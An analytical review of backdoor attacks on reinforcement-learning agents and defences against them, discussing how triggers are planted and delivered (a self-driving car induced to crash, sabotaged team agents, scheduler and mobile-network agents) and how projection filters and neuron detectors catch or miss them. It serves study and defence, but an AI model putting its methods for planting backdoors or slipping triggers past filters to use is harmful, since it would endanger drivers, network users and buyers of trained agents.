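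The self-driving car would have crashed almost as soon without accelerating. The gap was closing at $3.99 - 2.23 = 1.76$ metres per second, so the car would have closed the 2.17-metre gap in about 1.2 seconds at constant speed, compared with about one second with the acceleration. In a test on a two-lane road, the car accelerated at only 0.09 and still crashed.

This attack avoids a common weakness of single-action backdoors, which do harm only if the trigger appears at the right moment. Here the trigger is a dangerous situation that the attacker creates. Wang and colleagues also argue that the trigger stays active until the crash, because the gap only gets smaller.

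The congestion attack is less dramatic. The attacker slowed to 3.64 metres per second with the self-driving car 13.45 metres behind. The backdoored controller braked at 2.1 metres per second squared and then sped up again, whereas the normal one would have accelerated gently. About 25 seconds later, the traffic waves had returned and some cars came to a complete stop. When the attacker drove normally, the backdoored controller averaged a score of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the normal one.

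A human driver could plausibly do all of this, because the speeds are below 15 kilometres per hour and the triggers are ranges rather than exact values. In the two-lane test, the trigger was centred on a speed of 4.49 metres per second for the self-driving car, but the attack worked at 3.80.

However, the controller received exact speeds and positions from the simulator, while a real car would have to estimate them with noisy sensors. The attacker also doesn't control the whole trigger, which includes the self-driving car's own speed. The comparison of normal performance included no car slowing down in this way, so it can't show how often an innocent driver would cause the same crash.

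### Smaller and better-tuned triggers

Some researchers have tried to improve triggers by making them smaller, rarer or more effective. These changes can make a backdoor easier to plant and harder to notice without making the trigger easier to put in front of a real sensor.

BadRL, a 2023 attack, saves on poisoning. As Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, describe it, BadRL poisons only the steps where the difference

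$$\max_a Q(s, a) - Q(s, a^+)$$

is largest, with $a^+$ the target action. If the best action is worth 5 and the target action 1, the difference is 4, and BadRL will choose this step before one where the difference is 0.2. BadRL also tunes the trigger itself. On the TurtleBot3 it did better than TrojDRL and SleeperNets, so some of the benefit may carry over to a real camera. But it still failed in about half of the trials.

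Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, optimise when to start poisoning, which input to alter and what value to give it. The attack waits until a statistical test finds no further improvement in the agent's normal performance. It then ranks the inputs by their average influence on the policy's output and chooses the most influential. Finally, it uses gradients to find the value of that input, within the permitted range, that makes the target action most likely:

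$$v^* = \arg\max_{v \in [v_{\min},\, v_{\max}]} \pi\big(a^+ \mid \bar{s}[p \leftarrow v]\big).$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is a typical state, and $[p \leftarrow v]$ means that input $p$ is replaced with $v$.

In CartPole, the agent reads the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. If the attack chose the angle, it would overwrite that number and leave the other three unchanged. The new angle would be valid on its own, but it might not fit with the rate of turn or with the angle a moment earlier. Somebody who pushed a real pole to that angle would also change its rate of turn, and might knock it over even without a backdoor.

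Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can inject values into the agent's state at chosen times, and they call this threat model realistic. All nine of their tasks are simulated. With PPO, the attack success rates in the results table range from 87% to 100%. Some figures in the introduction are more favourable, such as 99.9% for Acrobot, a swinging two-part pendulum, which the table lists as 94.8%.

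Tuning also weakens the distinction between a backdoor and an adversarial example. The search for $v^*$ uses a policy that doesn't yet have the backdoor, so the chosen value may already push a normal agent towards the target action. By contrast, Kiourti and colleagues wanted a trigger that hardly affects a normal agent.

*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes SpecDRL, an attack designed to hide its trigger by placing subtle changes in less sensitive parts of the input. The paper reports success rates near 100% in 12 Atari environments. A camera would not reproduce such changes as exactly as a game program does.

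Suppose a faint pattern randomly raises or lowers each of 7,056 pixels by 2 brightness levels out of 255. A network could detect the pattern by multiplying each pixel's change by its expected sign and adding the results, which gives a total of 14,112. If each pixel had random noise of about 5 levels, the noise in the total would be only about 420, too little to hide the pattern. But if camera movement shifted the pattern by one pixel in the image, only about half the signs would match, and the total would fall to around zero. The attacker would also have to cover the camera's whole field of view with the pattern.

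### Why plant a backdoor if you control the input?

An attacker who can write into an agent's state can do a lot of harm even if the agent has no backdoor. They could make the LavaWorld robot walk into lava by replacing the code for lava with the code for empty floor, or make the CartPole agent drop its pole by reporting that it leans left when it leans right. On this view, the backdoor only adds work, because the attacker needs access to training as well as to the deployed agent.

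A backdoor can still be useful to an attacker whose access is short or limited. To deceive an agent without a backdoor, the attacker needs a false observation that suits the moment, so they have to know what is happening. Adversarial examples often require knowledge of the network too. Wang and colleagues point out that one backdoor trigger can work on any input and for any action the attacker chose in advance. A single false observation can also have a lasting effect on a backdoored agent with memory, such as the one Yang and colleagues redirected to the wrong corner of a grid. Without a backdoor, the attacker might have to keep up the deception for the whole journey.

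A backdoor can also make an agent do things that no plausible observation would lead an agent without the backdoor to do. In their 2025 paper on inception attacks, Rathbun and colleagues describe this direct control over the agent's behaviour as the purpose of a backdoor. The attacker who plants the backdoor doesn't have to be the one who uses it, since a dishonest supplier could sell the trigger to someone else.

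A supplier who also provides the preprocessing software can use it to add the trigger to the agent's observations without breaking in. The supplier could instead write code that overrules the agent directly, but a buyer might find that code by reading it, while a behaviour stored in a network's weights is much harder to spot. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* criticises earlier attacks for assuming too much access and proposes two ways to plant a backdoor with less, either through a training component or by editing the weights of a finished model. With both methods, the attacker still has to get the trigger into the observations later.

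These advantages shrink as the attacker gains more control of the input. A backdoor may add very little for an attacker who can rewrite every observation indefinitely. A fair test would give attackers the same access to a normal agent and a backdoored one, and compare the most harm they could do to each. Kiourti and colleagues' test of a normal agent doesn't make this comparison, because it used only their own patch and not a false image chosen to do harm.

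The objection also assumes that intercepting observations is unusually difficult, which may not be true for agents that read a data feed. Uddin and colleagues consider agents that control mobile phone networks. Such an agent makes a decision every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, using eight measurements, including data rates, error rates and signal strength, from each of the last 20 time steps. Training is expensive, so network operators buy trained agents from other companies. The attacker sells a backdoored agent and later alters the live measurements to activate the backdoor.

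A rescaled list of numbers can arrive through a data feed exactly as the attacker sent it, because no lens or lighting alters it. However, Uddin and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the live feed, and they tested the attacks on a dataset of network measurements. Their agent also has only two actions, one of which simply makes the service worse, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the attack would work with realistic controls.

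Somebody with a phone could influence the measurements without intercepting them, for example by walking behind a wall to weaken the signal. But this would probably not produce the trigger used in these experiments. Uddin and colleagues make the trigger by starting with a general worsening of the measurements and removing the part that resembles normal variation, which leaves a combination that the clean network hardly ever produces. A phone behind a wall produces an ordinary combination, in which signal strength and data rate fall together.

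Trading agents also depend on feeds. An attacker could alter prices and trading volumes on their way from the exchange, or change the real ones by buying and selling. The second method needs no access to the agent's systems, but it can be expensive, and it can't set the extra input that SleeperNets used as its trigger in the bitcoin task. Comparing two independent feeds could reveal a figure altered in only one of them, but it would be less likely to expose a real trade, which would appear in both.

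## Do triggers that occur naturally in the environment work?

Natural triggers often work in simulation. Researchers have trained agents to react to patterns of lava, colours on a wall, an opponent who stands still and the sizes of jobs arriving at a data centre. An attacker who uses such a trigger may not need to tamper with the agent's sensors or software, but loses some control because the trigger can also appear at the wrong time. When a trigger spans several steps, it is often unclear whether the environment would ever produce the whole sequence.

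### Two tasks for one network

In 2021 Ashcraft and Karra treated the backdoor as a second task. One network learns from several copies of the environment running in parallel. In most copies the agent earns its normal reward, while in the others the trigger is present and the agent earns the attacker's reward. The attacker mainly has to choose the right proportion of triggered data. Training often succeeded when that proportion was 10% to 20%, for example with eight clean copies and two triggered ones.

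The main test used the modified lava-crossing task, where the trigger is a cross or T of lava. When the agent sees this pattern, it earns a reward only for entering one of the pattern's squares. After 40 million frames (single observations), the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes in which it saw the trigger. This is a good result, but it comes from a single agent, and the 94% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The run also differs from the eight-to-two recipe because the trigger was active in all ten copies. The agent still learned the normal task, so the lava lines presumably met in only some of the episodes.

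In the team-capture game Pursuit, Ashcraft and Karra first trained the team normally, then retrained one of its four agents with a different reward. This agent earned the usual capture reward whenever it saw that it was one step from completing a capture, and a penalty if it completed it. After about 1.2 million frames, its average reward levelled off at around 250. If the capture reward was 5, the usual value in this environment, the agent must have stopped just short of a capture at least 50 times per episode.

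The agent learned to sabotage its team, but the trigger is so common that a buyer who watched a few episodes would notice the team rarely caught anything. The paper doesn't report the agent's performance without the trigger, which seems nearly impossible to measure when the trigger appears so often.

Ashcraft and Karra also trained two agents with artificial triggers to play Boxing. One reacts to the rescaled game memory and the other to a grey patch in the top left corner of the screen. The attacker reverses the sign of the reward when the trigger is present, so the agent learns to lose. Without the trigger, both agents won by 52 points on average. With it, the first lost by 66 and the second by 60.

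The Boxing agents needed 21 and 25 million frames, compared with 40 million for the lava cross. This is weak evidence that artificial triggers are easier to learn, because boxing and crossing lava are different tasks, and the lava agent may have learned its backdoor well before the run ended.

### Four environments

Ashcraft and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to four environments, one of them with an artificial trigger.

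| Environment | Normal task | Trigger | Behaviour with the trigger | Clean success | Triggered success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Reach the goal through a gap in the lava | Every number in the observation shifted or multiplied (artificial) | Enter any lava square | 98–99% | 98% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Reach the goal among ten scattered lava squares | Five lava squares in a cross | Enter a square of the cross | 100% | 93% |
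| Colorful Memory | Choose the object that matches the one in the first room | Particular colours on 3, 9 or 12 wall squares | Choose the other object | 100% | 100% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Drive to the green circle | Two moving blocks at set angles and a set distance | Drive to the red circle | 98% | 98% |

The success rates for the first three environments were measured on selected models. In LavaWorld, most training runs stopped as soon as the model passed 98% on the normal task and 95% on the triggered one. In Randomized LavaWorld, the researchers analysed only models that reached at least 90% on both tasks. In Colorful Memory, they analysed only models that reached 100%, which guaranteed an average of 100% however many other models failed. They didn't filter the 40 backdoored models in Modified Safety Gymnasium, so its 98% is a much better guide to what an attacker could expect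 from a single attempt.

Ashcraft and colleagues also tested agents without a backdoor on the natural triggers, but not on the artificial one. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, these agents drove to the red circle in 3% to 4% of triggered episodes. In Colorful Memory, they chose the wrong object in 2% to 5%. The backdoor therefore accounts for almost all of the triggered behaviour in both environments.

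In Randomized LavaWorld, agents without a backdoor scored 23% to 25% on the triggered task. They never walked into lava in clean episodes, so they probably did not enter the cross this often. The scoring more likely explains the result, because it counts an agent as correct if it reaches the goal without seeing the cross. If a quarter of the backdoored agents' episodes also counted as correct for this reason, the agents entered the cross in $(93-25)/75$, or about 91%, of the episodes in which they saw it, which is still a high rate.

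### Are natural triggers harder to learn?

Ashcraft and colleagues also report how many models succeeded in a larger set of experiments, without selecting the models first. They count a model as successful if it reaches 95% on the task in question.

| Environment | Models without a backdoor, normal task | Backdoored models, normal task | Backdoored models, triggered task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld (artificial trigger) | 415 of 450 (92%) | 419 of 450 (93%) | 242 of 450 (54%) |
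| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100%) | 622 of 741 (84%) | 99 of 741 (13%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50%) | 310 of 360 (86%) | 242 of 360 (67%) |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100%) | 240 of 240 (100%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) |

Natural triggers are not always harder to learn than artificial ones, although the 13% for the lava cross makes them look difficult. If they were, LavaWorld would have the highest figure in the last column, but it comes third.

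The environments also differ in almost everything else that affects learning. The Colorful Memory agents have a network with memory. The LavaWorld agents trained for at most 5 million frames and the Randomized LavaWorld agents for up to 50 million, while the Colorful Memory settings allowed 4 billion. The Safety Gymnasium robot learned with a different algorithm from the others.

Several features of Randomized LavaWorld probably made its backdoor harder to learn. The agent has to enter a square of the trigger, whereas in LavaWorld any lava square will do. The experiments also included other patterns, such as an arrow of three lava squares. Some agents may have had to react only to arrows that pointed in a particular direction, which Ashcraft and colleagues note is harder because the agent doesn't know which way it is facing. The 95% threshold is also strict, since even the selected models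 averaged only 93% with the cross, and many of them would fail it.

The blocks in Modified Safety Gymnasium are natural objects, but they affect the network's input rather like an artificial patch, because they hold the same few LiDAR readings nearly constant. The LavaWorld trigger instead requires the robot to learn to find lava under a second set of codes. A trigger that always produces the same few numbers in the same places may be easy to learn, whether or not the environment can produce it.

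Researchers would have to put both kinds of trigger into the same environment to isolate the effect. Half of the agents in Randomized LavaWorld could learn to react to the cross and the other half to a rescaled observation, with the same network, training time and required behaviour. The 2021 and 2025 experiments don't include such a test.

How backdoors affected the normal task also depended on the environment. In Randomized LavaWorld, 84% of the backdoored models learned the task, compared with all of the models without a backdoor. In Colorful Memory, 86% of the backdoored models learned it, compared with 50% of those without a backdoor. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the backdoored models may have benefited from the extra training that the backdoor required. A buyer who chose the agent with the better test results could therefore end up with the backdoored one.

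### Triggers that appear early, go unseen or look like something else

A natural trigger can set off the backdoor by accident while the victim is still testing the agent. Ashcraft and colleagues assume that a suspicious victim would discard the model, so one accident could end the attack. By the earlier estimate, the lava cross appears naturally in about one episode in 2,400, so it would appear at least once in about 4% of 100-episode trials and about 34% of 1,000-episode trials.

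How much this matters depends on the behaviour. A robot that has never touched lava would attract attention if it suddenly stepped into it, but an agent in Colorful Memory that picks the wrong object makes a kind of mistake that agents without a backdoor also make.

The agent can also miss the trigger. The researchers could allow for this in their scoring, but missed triggers would still lower a real attacker's success rate. If a deployed robot in Randomized LavaWorld failed to see the cross a quarter of the time and entered it in 91% of the remaining episodes, the attack would succeed in about 68% of attempts. Colorful Memory avoids this problem because the agent always sees the walls that carry the trigger.

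Ashcraft and colleagues changed four of the eight clean copies of the environment to stop the Colorful Memory agents from reacting to walls that only resembled the trigger. In these four, the software paints the trigger's colours on the walls and then changes a few of them at random. The agent earns its normal reward there, so it learns not to treat an almost correct pattern as the trigger.

An agent would rarely learn this from ordinary clean episodes, because only about one episode in 10,700 has a random wall that differs from a nine-square trigger in at most two squares. After the change, four of the ten training copies contained a near match. Ashcraft and colleagues report that this reduced unwanted activations and improved performance overall, but they don't give before-and-after figures.

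A stricter trigger might also fail when the attacker wants it to work. If the trigger is a yellow wall and a camera in poor light shows it as grey, an agent that has learned to ignore near matches might ignore the real trigger too. The attacker wants the agent to ignore near matches while the buyer tests it but respond to them afterwards, which is difficult because both behaviours depend on the same training.

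Ashcraft and colleagues also see natural occurrence as an advantage, since it can save the attacker work at deployment. If 10,000 robots each completed ten episodes a day in Randomized LavaWorld, the cross would appear about 42 times a day across the fleet, but a buyer who tested one robot for 100 episodes would probably never see it. Such a trigger would suit an attacker who wanted to damage the manufacturer's reputation, but it would be useless for stopping a particular robot on a particular day.

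### An opponent who stands still

In *BACKDOORL* (2021), the trigger is something another player does. Two simulated bodies compete in a race, a blocking game or a sumo match, and when the opponent stands still, the victim switches to a policy that loses. The attacker is a developer who trains the victim in three steps:

1. A separate agent learns to lose quickly. It receives the normal reward $R_t$ with its sign reversed, plus a constant penalty $c < 0$ at every step, so it maximises $\sum_t \gamma^t (c - R_t)$.
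2. A simple program plays the victim's part. It follows a normal policy until the opponent performs the trigger, then follows the losing one. The attacker records these games.
3. An LSTM, a network with memory, learns to imitate the recordings. They don't contain a signal that says whether the trigger has occurred, so the network has to infer it from what it observes and remember it.

The losing policy has to lose quickly because the network's memory of the trigger fades. In the two-legged race, it lost after 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for a body that did nothing.

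| Contest | Victim wins, no trigger → trigger | Draws | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged bodies | 49.9% → 23.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% | 45.0% → 73.8% |
| Race, two-legged bodies | 47.1% → 9.9% | 0.7% → 69.3% | 52.2% → 20.8% |
| Blocking game | 49.9% → 17.0% | no draws possible | 50.1% → 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 42.2% → 54.7% | 29.7% → 34.4% |

The victim won less often in every contest, but this didn't always help the opponent. In the two-legged race, the opponent's wins fell from 52% to 21% because most races ended in a draw. The paper's reported rise of 4 to 33 percentage points in the victim's losses doesn't account for this race. The attack there would be useful to someone who only wanted to stop the victim from winning, but not to someone who had bet on the opponent.

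There is also no test of a normal victim against an opponent who stands still. The opponent in the races pauses at the start, and a two-legged body that stops moving its joints may fall over. The pause, rather than the backdoor, could therefore have caused some of the draws. This explanation is less plausible in the blocking game, where the opponent won far more often after pausing.

Longer pauses generally worked better. In the four-legged race, the victim won 40.9% of the time after a five-step pause and 5.0% after a 100-step pause. Other gestures also worked. In the blocking game, the victim won 21.8% of the time when the opponent shifted left and never when the opponent bent its left arm. The attacker can choose from several legal movements, but a long pause or an odd gesture is easier for a spectator to notice.

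Whether the pause is natural depends on which opponents count as part of the environment. *BACKDOORL* uses the standard result that if the opponent follows a fixed policy, the victim's two-player game becomes a one-player task with the opponent's choices built into the transition probabilities. The set of possible observations then depends on the opponent. Every opponent is allowed to stand still, so the pause is in distribution if the environment can include any opponent. But it may be out of distribution if the clean environment contains only opponents who have learned to win, since they may never stand still for 30 steps. The trigger in *BACKDOORL* is deliberately a movement that a normal opponent would not make too often.

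This distinction matters less to an attacker than to a theorist. Anyone who can enter the contest can stand still, and so can deliver the trigger under either definition.

### An opponent who rewards mistakes

*BACKDOORL* still requires full control over the victim's training. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) removes this requirement. The attacker only supplies an opponent for the victim to train against, and never sees or changes the victim's observations, rewards or network.

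The practice opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it does nothing for four steps. If the victim responds with the attacker's chosen sequence, for example by also doing nothing for four steps, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. The victim gains points and learns to repeat the response. Once the opponent has given away enough points, it goes back to playing normally. As in the Daze attack, the attacker changes what happens after the victim acts rather than editing the reward.

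When the trigger probability in training was 3%, the victim gave the chosen response to between 31% and 91% of triggers, depending on the game, the learning algorithm and the network. Networks with memory gave it more often in every case. In the Atari game Boxing, one algorithm reached 91.3% with memory and 35.0% without it. Both kinds of network read the last ten frames, so both could see the whole pause. Liu and colleagues think memory helps because the reward arrives only after the response, and a network that can track longer histories can connect the two more easily.

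The Pong experiments include a control that *BACKDOORL* lacks, because they also test the pauses on agents without a backdoor. The pauses did not hurt these agents, whose average score rose slightly, from 18.9 to 19.4, when the opponent spent 30% of its time pausing. Under the same conditions, a backdoored agent's score fell from 15.3 to 9.4.

When the opponent never paused, the backdoored Pong agent scored 15.3, about a fifth less than the normal agent's 18.9. A buyer who had trained another agent against an honest opponent might notice the difference, although Liu and colleagues say that the backdoor doesn't interfere with normal play. The damage from the trigger depends on how often the opponent pauses. In Boxing, the backdoored agent's score fell by 84% when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger, but only by 18% when it spent 10%.

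Liu and colleagues also tested TrojDRL and *BACKDOORL* in Boxing with the same type of network, the same target response and 3% poisoning. *BACKDOORL* succeeded 93.6% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the new attack, which they describe as performing on par with the earlier ones. Because TrojDRL alters the victim's observations, this test comes closer than the four environments to comparing an artificial trigger with a natural one on the same task. It still can't isolate the trigger's effect, because each attack also trains the victim differently.

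A full four-step pause probably occurs naturally in play. In the game Surround, the backdoored agent did nothing for four steps in a row about 0.7% of the time when it played a normal opponent. If ordinary opponents pause about as often, the trigger would appear by chance about once in every 140 stretches of four steps. The pause would look unremarkable, but the agent would sometimes show the backdoor behaviour in games with no attacker.

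### Patterns in the sizes of jobs

A sequence can also be possible but extremely rare. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked an agent that assigns computing jobs to ten virtual machines. The trigger is a set of conditions on the differences between the sizes of consecutive jobs. If $d_0$ to $d_3$ are four sizes in a row, measured in millions of instructions, one of their four triggers requires

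$$-3 < d_1 - d_0 < -2.6, \quad 90 < d_2 - d_1 < 100, \quad -25 < d_3 - d_2 < -12, \quad 70 < d_3 - d_0 < 79.$$

The sizes 155, 152.2, 247 and 230 satisfy all these conditions. During training, the attacker changes some job sizes to fit the pattern and replaces the reward $r$, which lies between 0 and 1, with $1 - r$ for the next seven jobs. A network with memory learns to schedule those seven jobs badly and then return to normal scheduling.

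Across the four triggers, the backdoored agents kept an average of 97.8% of their normal performance when the trigger was absent. Performance fell after 97.5% of triggers. This success rate measures harm over several decisions, which is more informative than the probability of a single target action. Yu and colleagues limited both the trigger and its effect to at most ten steps, because longer ones would require a larger network and more training.

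The job sizes follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. Each size in the example is unremarkable on its own, within 2.4 standard deviations of the mean. But if job sizes are independent, the probability that four consecutive jobs satisfy all the conditions is only about 1 in 70 million. At 20 jobs per second, this would happen about once every six weeks. The sequence is in distribution by the 2021 definition, but a buyer would be very unlikely to see it in a trial.

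This estimate assumes that the network has learned all four conditions. If it reacted only to the jump of 90 to 100 between two jobs, the backdoor would activate about once in 1,900 jobs, or every minute and a half. Even then it would spoil only about four jobs in every thousand, which would barely change the clean performance figure. Yu and colleagues don't report how their agents respond to near matches, so the true rate could be anywhere between these two estimates.

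Yu and colleagues suggest that a cloud customer could deliver the trigger by sending four requests of the right sizes in a row. This requires no access to the scheduler, but other customers' jobs could arrive in between and break the pattern. If other jobs arrive at an average of 20 per second, the chance of an uninterrupted sequence is $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%, when the four requests arrive within a hundredth of a second. If they take a tenth of a second, the chance is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by writing the pattern directly into the list of jobs. A real attacker could try repeatedly, however, and might succeed when few other people were using the service.

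### When only the frames are natural

Triggers based on movement have developed further since *BACKDOORL*. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) attack teams of cooperating agents, mainly in battles from the strategy game StarCraft, by planting a backdoor in just one member of the team. The trigger combines a series of moves by an enemy unit with conditions on where that unit is relative to the backdoored agent. They take this trigger from their earlier attack, *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

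In one example, the trigger is an enemy unit moving back and forth for five steps. Its horizontal distance from the agent must be between 0.98 and 1.00 at one step, between 0.68 and 0.70 at the next, then between 0.98 and 1.00 again. After the trigger, the agent behaves badly for 20 or 40 steps. In the games Fang and colleagues examined, it left the battle and drew some of its teammates out of position. Without the trigger, backdoored teams of three to eight agents won 91% to 96% of battles, compared with 95% to 98% for clean teams. With the trigger, the backdoored teams won at most 18%.

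All of the enemy's moves are legal, but the researchers' software waits until an enemy unit is in the right starting position, takes control of it for the length of the trigger, and then returns it to the game's normal controller. That controller may never move a unit back and forth like this. If so, the sequence would be out of distribution for an environment that contains only computer-controlled enemies, even though each frame would be natural. A human player controlling the unit could make the same moves, but would have to stay within very narrow limits while the agent was also moving. A program playing for the attacker could do this more easily.

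Fang and colleagues also use their attack in Pursuit, where the answer is different. The trigger is a target that moves west, south, east and then north, starting two squares away from the backdoored agent in each direction. Targets in Pursuit normally move at random. If a target is equally likely to move in any of the four directions or stay put, and the agent doesn't move, a target in the right starting position will complete the sequence with probability $(1/5)^4$, or 1 in 625. The same kind of trigger can therefore be fully natural in one environment, while in another only its individual frames occur naturally.

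Some formal definitions make this difference easy to miss. *Plan2Cleanse* divides the states of a game into normal and triggered ones, and includes the history that activates the trigger in the state. A sequence then becomes a single state, and a patch is a trigger of length one. This is mathematically convenient, but such a state is natural only if the environment can produce the whole history, so checking the latest frame isn't enough.

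An attacker can also change only how often each sequence occurs, without making any sequence impossible. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, the attacker observes part of the system and slightly changes the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The attacker designs the policy and these changes together.

Suppose a robot can take either of two equally fast routes, one of them along a ledge. It slips on 10% of its steps, and its dishonest supplier has trained it to prefer the ledge. Someone could raise that rate to 15% by making the floor slightly more slippery. Over 100 steps the robot would slip about 15 times instead of 10, a difference that could easily arise by chance, but it would fall off the ledge more often. The robot doesn't have to recognise the trigger, because its usual route already makes the extra slips dangerous.

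## Do defences work only against out-of-distribution triggers?

Some defences can stop naturally occurring triggers, but researchers have tested most defences on patches and other artificial patterns. One well-known defence has a mathematical guarantee that holds only if the trigger changes the observation solely in directions in which clean observations hardly vary. Not every out-of-distribution trigger does this, so the guarantee excludes some artificial triggers as well as many natural ones.

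### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a buyer who can't afford to retrain a suspicious agent but can run it in a clean environment. The buyer places a filter in front of the network. As Uddin and colleagues restate the method, it has five steps:

1. Run the agent without triggers and record $n$ observations, each a list of $D$ numbers.
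2. Subtract the average observation $\hat\mu$ and compute the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors $u_1, \dots, u_D$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$. The eigenvectors are directions at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the observations in that direction.
4. Keep the $d$ directions with the most variance. Together they span the safe subspace $E$, and the other directions span its complement, $E^\perp$.
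5. While the agent is in use, replace each observation $s$ with its projection onto the safe subspace:

$$\hat{s} = \hat\mu + \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top (s - \hat\mu).$$

The guarantee limits how much return the agent can lose. If $V^*$ is the value of the best policy without triggers and $\hat{V}$ is the value of the filtered agent under attack, then

$$V^* - \hat{V} \le \frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\sum_{i=d+1}^{D} \lambda_i} + \epsilon.$$

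Here $L$ limits how quickly the policy's output can change with its input. The first term is the loss from discarding the low-variance directions, and $\epsilon$ is the error from estimating the safe subspace with a limited sample. The guarantee requires that the whole trigger lie in $E^\perp$ and that the backdoored policy behave optimally on clean observations.

According to Bharti and colleagues, the filter's guarantee requires on the order of $D/((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2)$ clean observations. For an Atari agent that reads four images of 84 by 84 pixels, $D$ is 28,224. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the formula gives about 2.8 trillion observations, ignoring constant factors. Experiments have used tens of thousands at most, so the evidence that the filter works in practice comes from tests rather than from the guarantee.

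### One trigger that disappears and one that stays

For example, a hypothetical robot might have two wheel-speed sensors that nearly always agree. Relative to each sensor's mean, four clean observations are $(3, 3)$, $(-3, -3)$, $(0.1, -0.1)$ and $(-0.1, 0.1)$. The variance is 9 along the diagonal, where both readings rise and fall together, and only 0.01 perpendicular to it. With $d = 1$, the safe subspace is the diagonal, and the filter replaces each reading with the average of the two.

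Suppose the true observation is $(1, 1)$. A trigger that adds $(2, -2)$ produces $(3, -1)$, which the filter turns back into $(1, 1)$, so the agent never receives the trigger. A trigger that adds $(2, 2)$ produces $(3, 3)$, which the filter leaves unchanged.

The second trigger is in distribution, since $(3, 3)$ is one of the clean observations. But the filter checks only the direction of a change, not its size, so a trigger that adds $(20, 20)$ also passes through unchanged, although $(21, 21)$ is far outside the clean range.

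It also turns the genuine observation $(0.1, -0.1)$ into $(0, 0)$. If the robot used that small difference to detect a slipping wheel, it would lose that information.

### The corner patch and the missing tile

In 2024, Vyas and colleagues tried the filter on two backdoored Breakout agents. One agent's trigger was a white 3-by-3 square in the corner, and the other's was a missing tile in the wall.

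With enough clean samples, the filter neutralised the corner patch, and the agent did better with the patch and the filter than it had in the clean game. The filter left the missing tile in the image, and the agent's performance didn't recover at any sample size tested. A second experiment kept the sample at 32,768 observations and varied the number of directions. With 20,000 directions, the filter removed the patch without harming the agent's play. With the missing tile, performance improved slightly once the number of directions passed 25,000, but it was still poor at 28,000, the highest number tested.

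Pixel variance explains the difference. If the corner has the same colour in every clean frame, its pixels have no variance, and the filter resets them to that colour. Tiles often disappear in normal play, so their pixels vary a lot and the filter has to preserve those changes.

The safe subspace also contains images that the game can't produce. If it has a separate direction for each tile, it includes every combination of present and missing tiles, even a gap behind an undamaged row. By the 2021 definition, the missing tile is therefore an out-of-distribution trigger that gets past the filter. The filter might also erase a genuine event that happens once in a million frames, because such an event adds almost no variance.

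This is one trigger in one game, but the reason the filter fails applies to any trigger that changes the same inputs as normal events do. Attack researchers sometimes rule out such triggers. Gao and colleagues, for example, confine their trigger to $E^\perp$, where this filter would remove it.

### Looking inside the network

A trigger that looks normal still has to change what the agent does, so it may leave a trace in the network's neurons. Vyas and colleagues looked for this in the 2021 lava-crossing task, where the trigger is a cross of lava. They trained one normal and one backdoored agent for 60 million frames each, and both succeeded in about 95% of trigger-free episodes. In the backdoored agent, many neurons behaved differently when the cross was in view than when the goal was in view.

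Their detector learns only from clean episodes. It records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 of them and sets a normal range for each neuron, such as the 2nd to the 98th percentile. It then counts the activations outside these ranges in a new episode and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold.

The best version detected 92% of triggered episodes and raised a false alarm in 3% of clean ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.94. The paper reports the best AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered episode above a random clean one, as 0.96 in the introduction and 0.98 in the results.

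This is better evidence about a natural trigger than the Breakout test, because the environment itself can produce the cross. But Vyas and colleagues didn't try the detector on the missing tile or the filter on the lava cross, so their results don't show that the detector catches the trigger the filter missed.

The 92% also flatters the detector somewhat, because it comes from the best of the 720 combinations the researchers tried (nine pairs of percentiles with 80 thresholds each). A defender can measure false alarms on clean episodes but can't tell which combination will catch an unknown trigger. This may not matter much, since most of the nine pairs had an AUC above 0.95.

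False alarms are a bigger problem when triggers are rare. If an attacker triggered one episode in 1,000, 100,000 episodes would include 100 attacks. The detector would catch about 92 of them but also raise about 3,000 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms would be real. The detector also labels whole episodes, so its 92% detection rate doesn't show how often the alarm would come before the robot stepped into the lava.

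### Radio measurements and the same assumption

Uddin and colleagues' defence for mobile networks, ORAN-DEFEND (July 2026), uses the same filter. Each observation has 160 numbers, and the safe subspace has 20 dimensions. They estimated the subspace from 2,048 clean observations and tested the defence against TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and the inception attack.

Under attack, the agents' return fell from slightly above zero to about −4.7. The filter recovered all of the lost return and prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful actions. The size of the filter's correction, measured as the distance between an observation and its projection, also served as a detector, with an AUC between 0.98 and 1.00.

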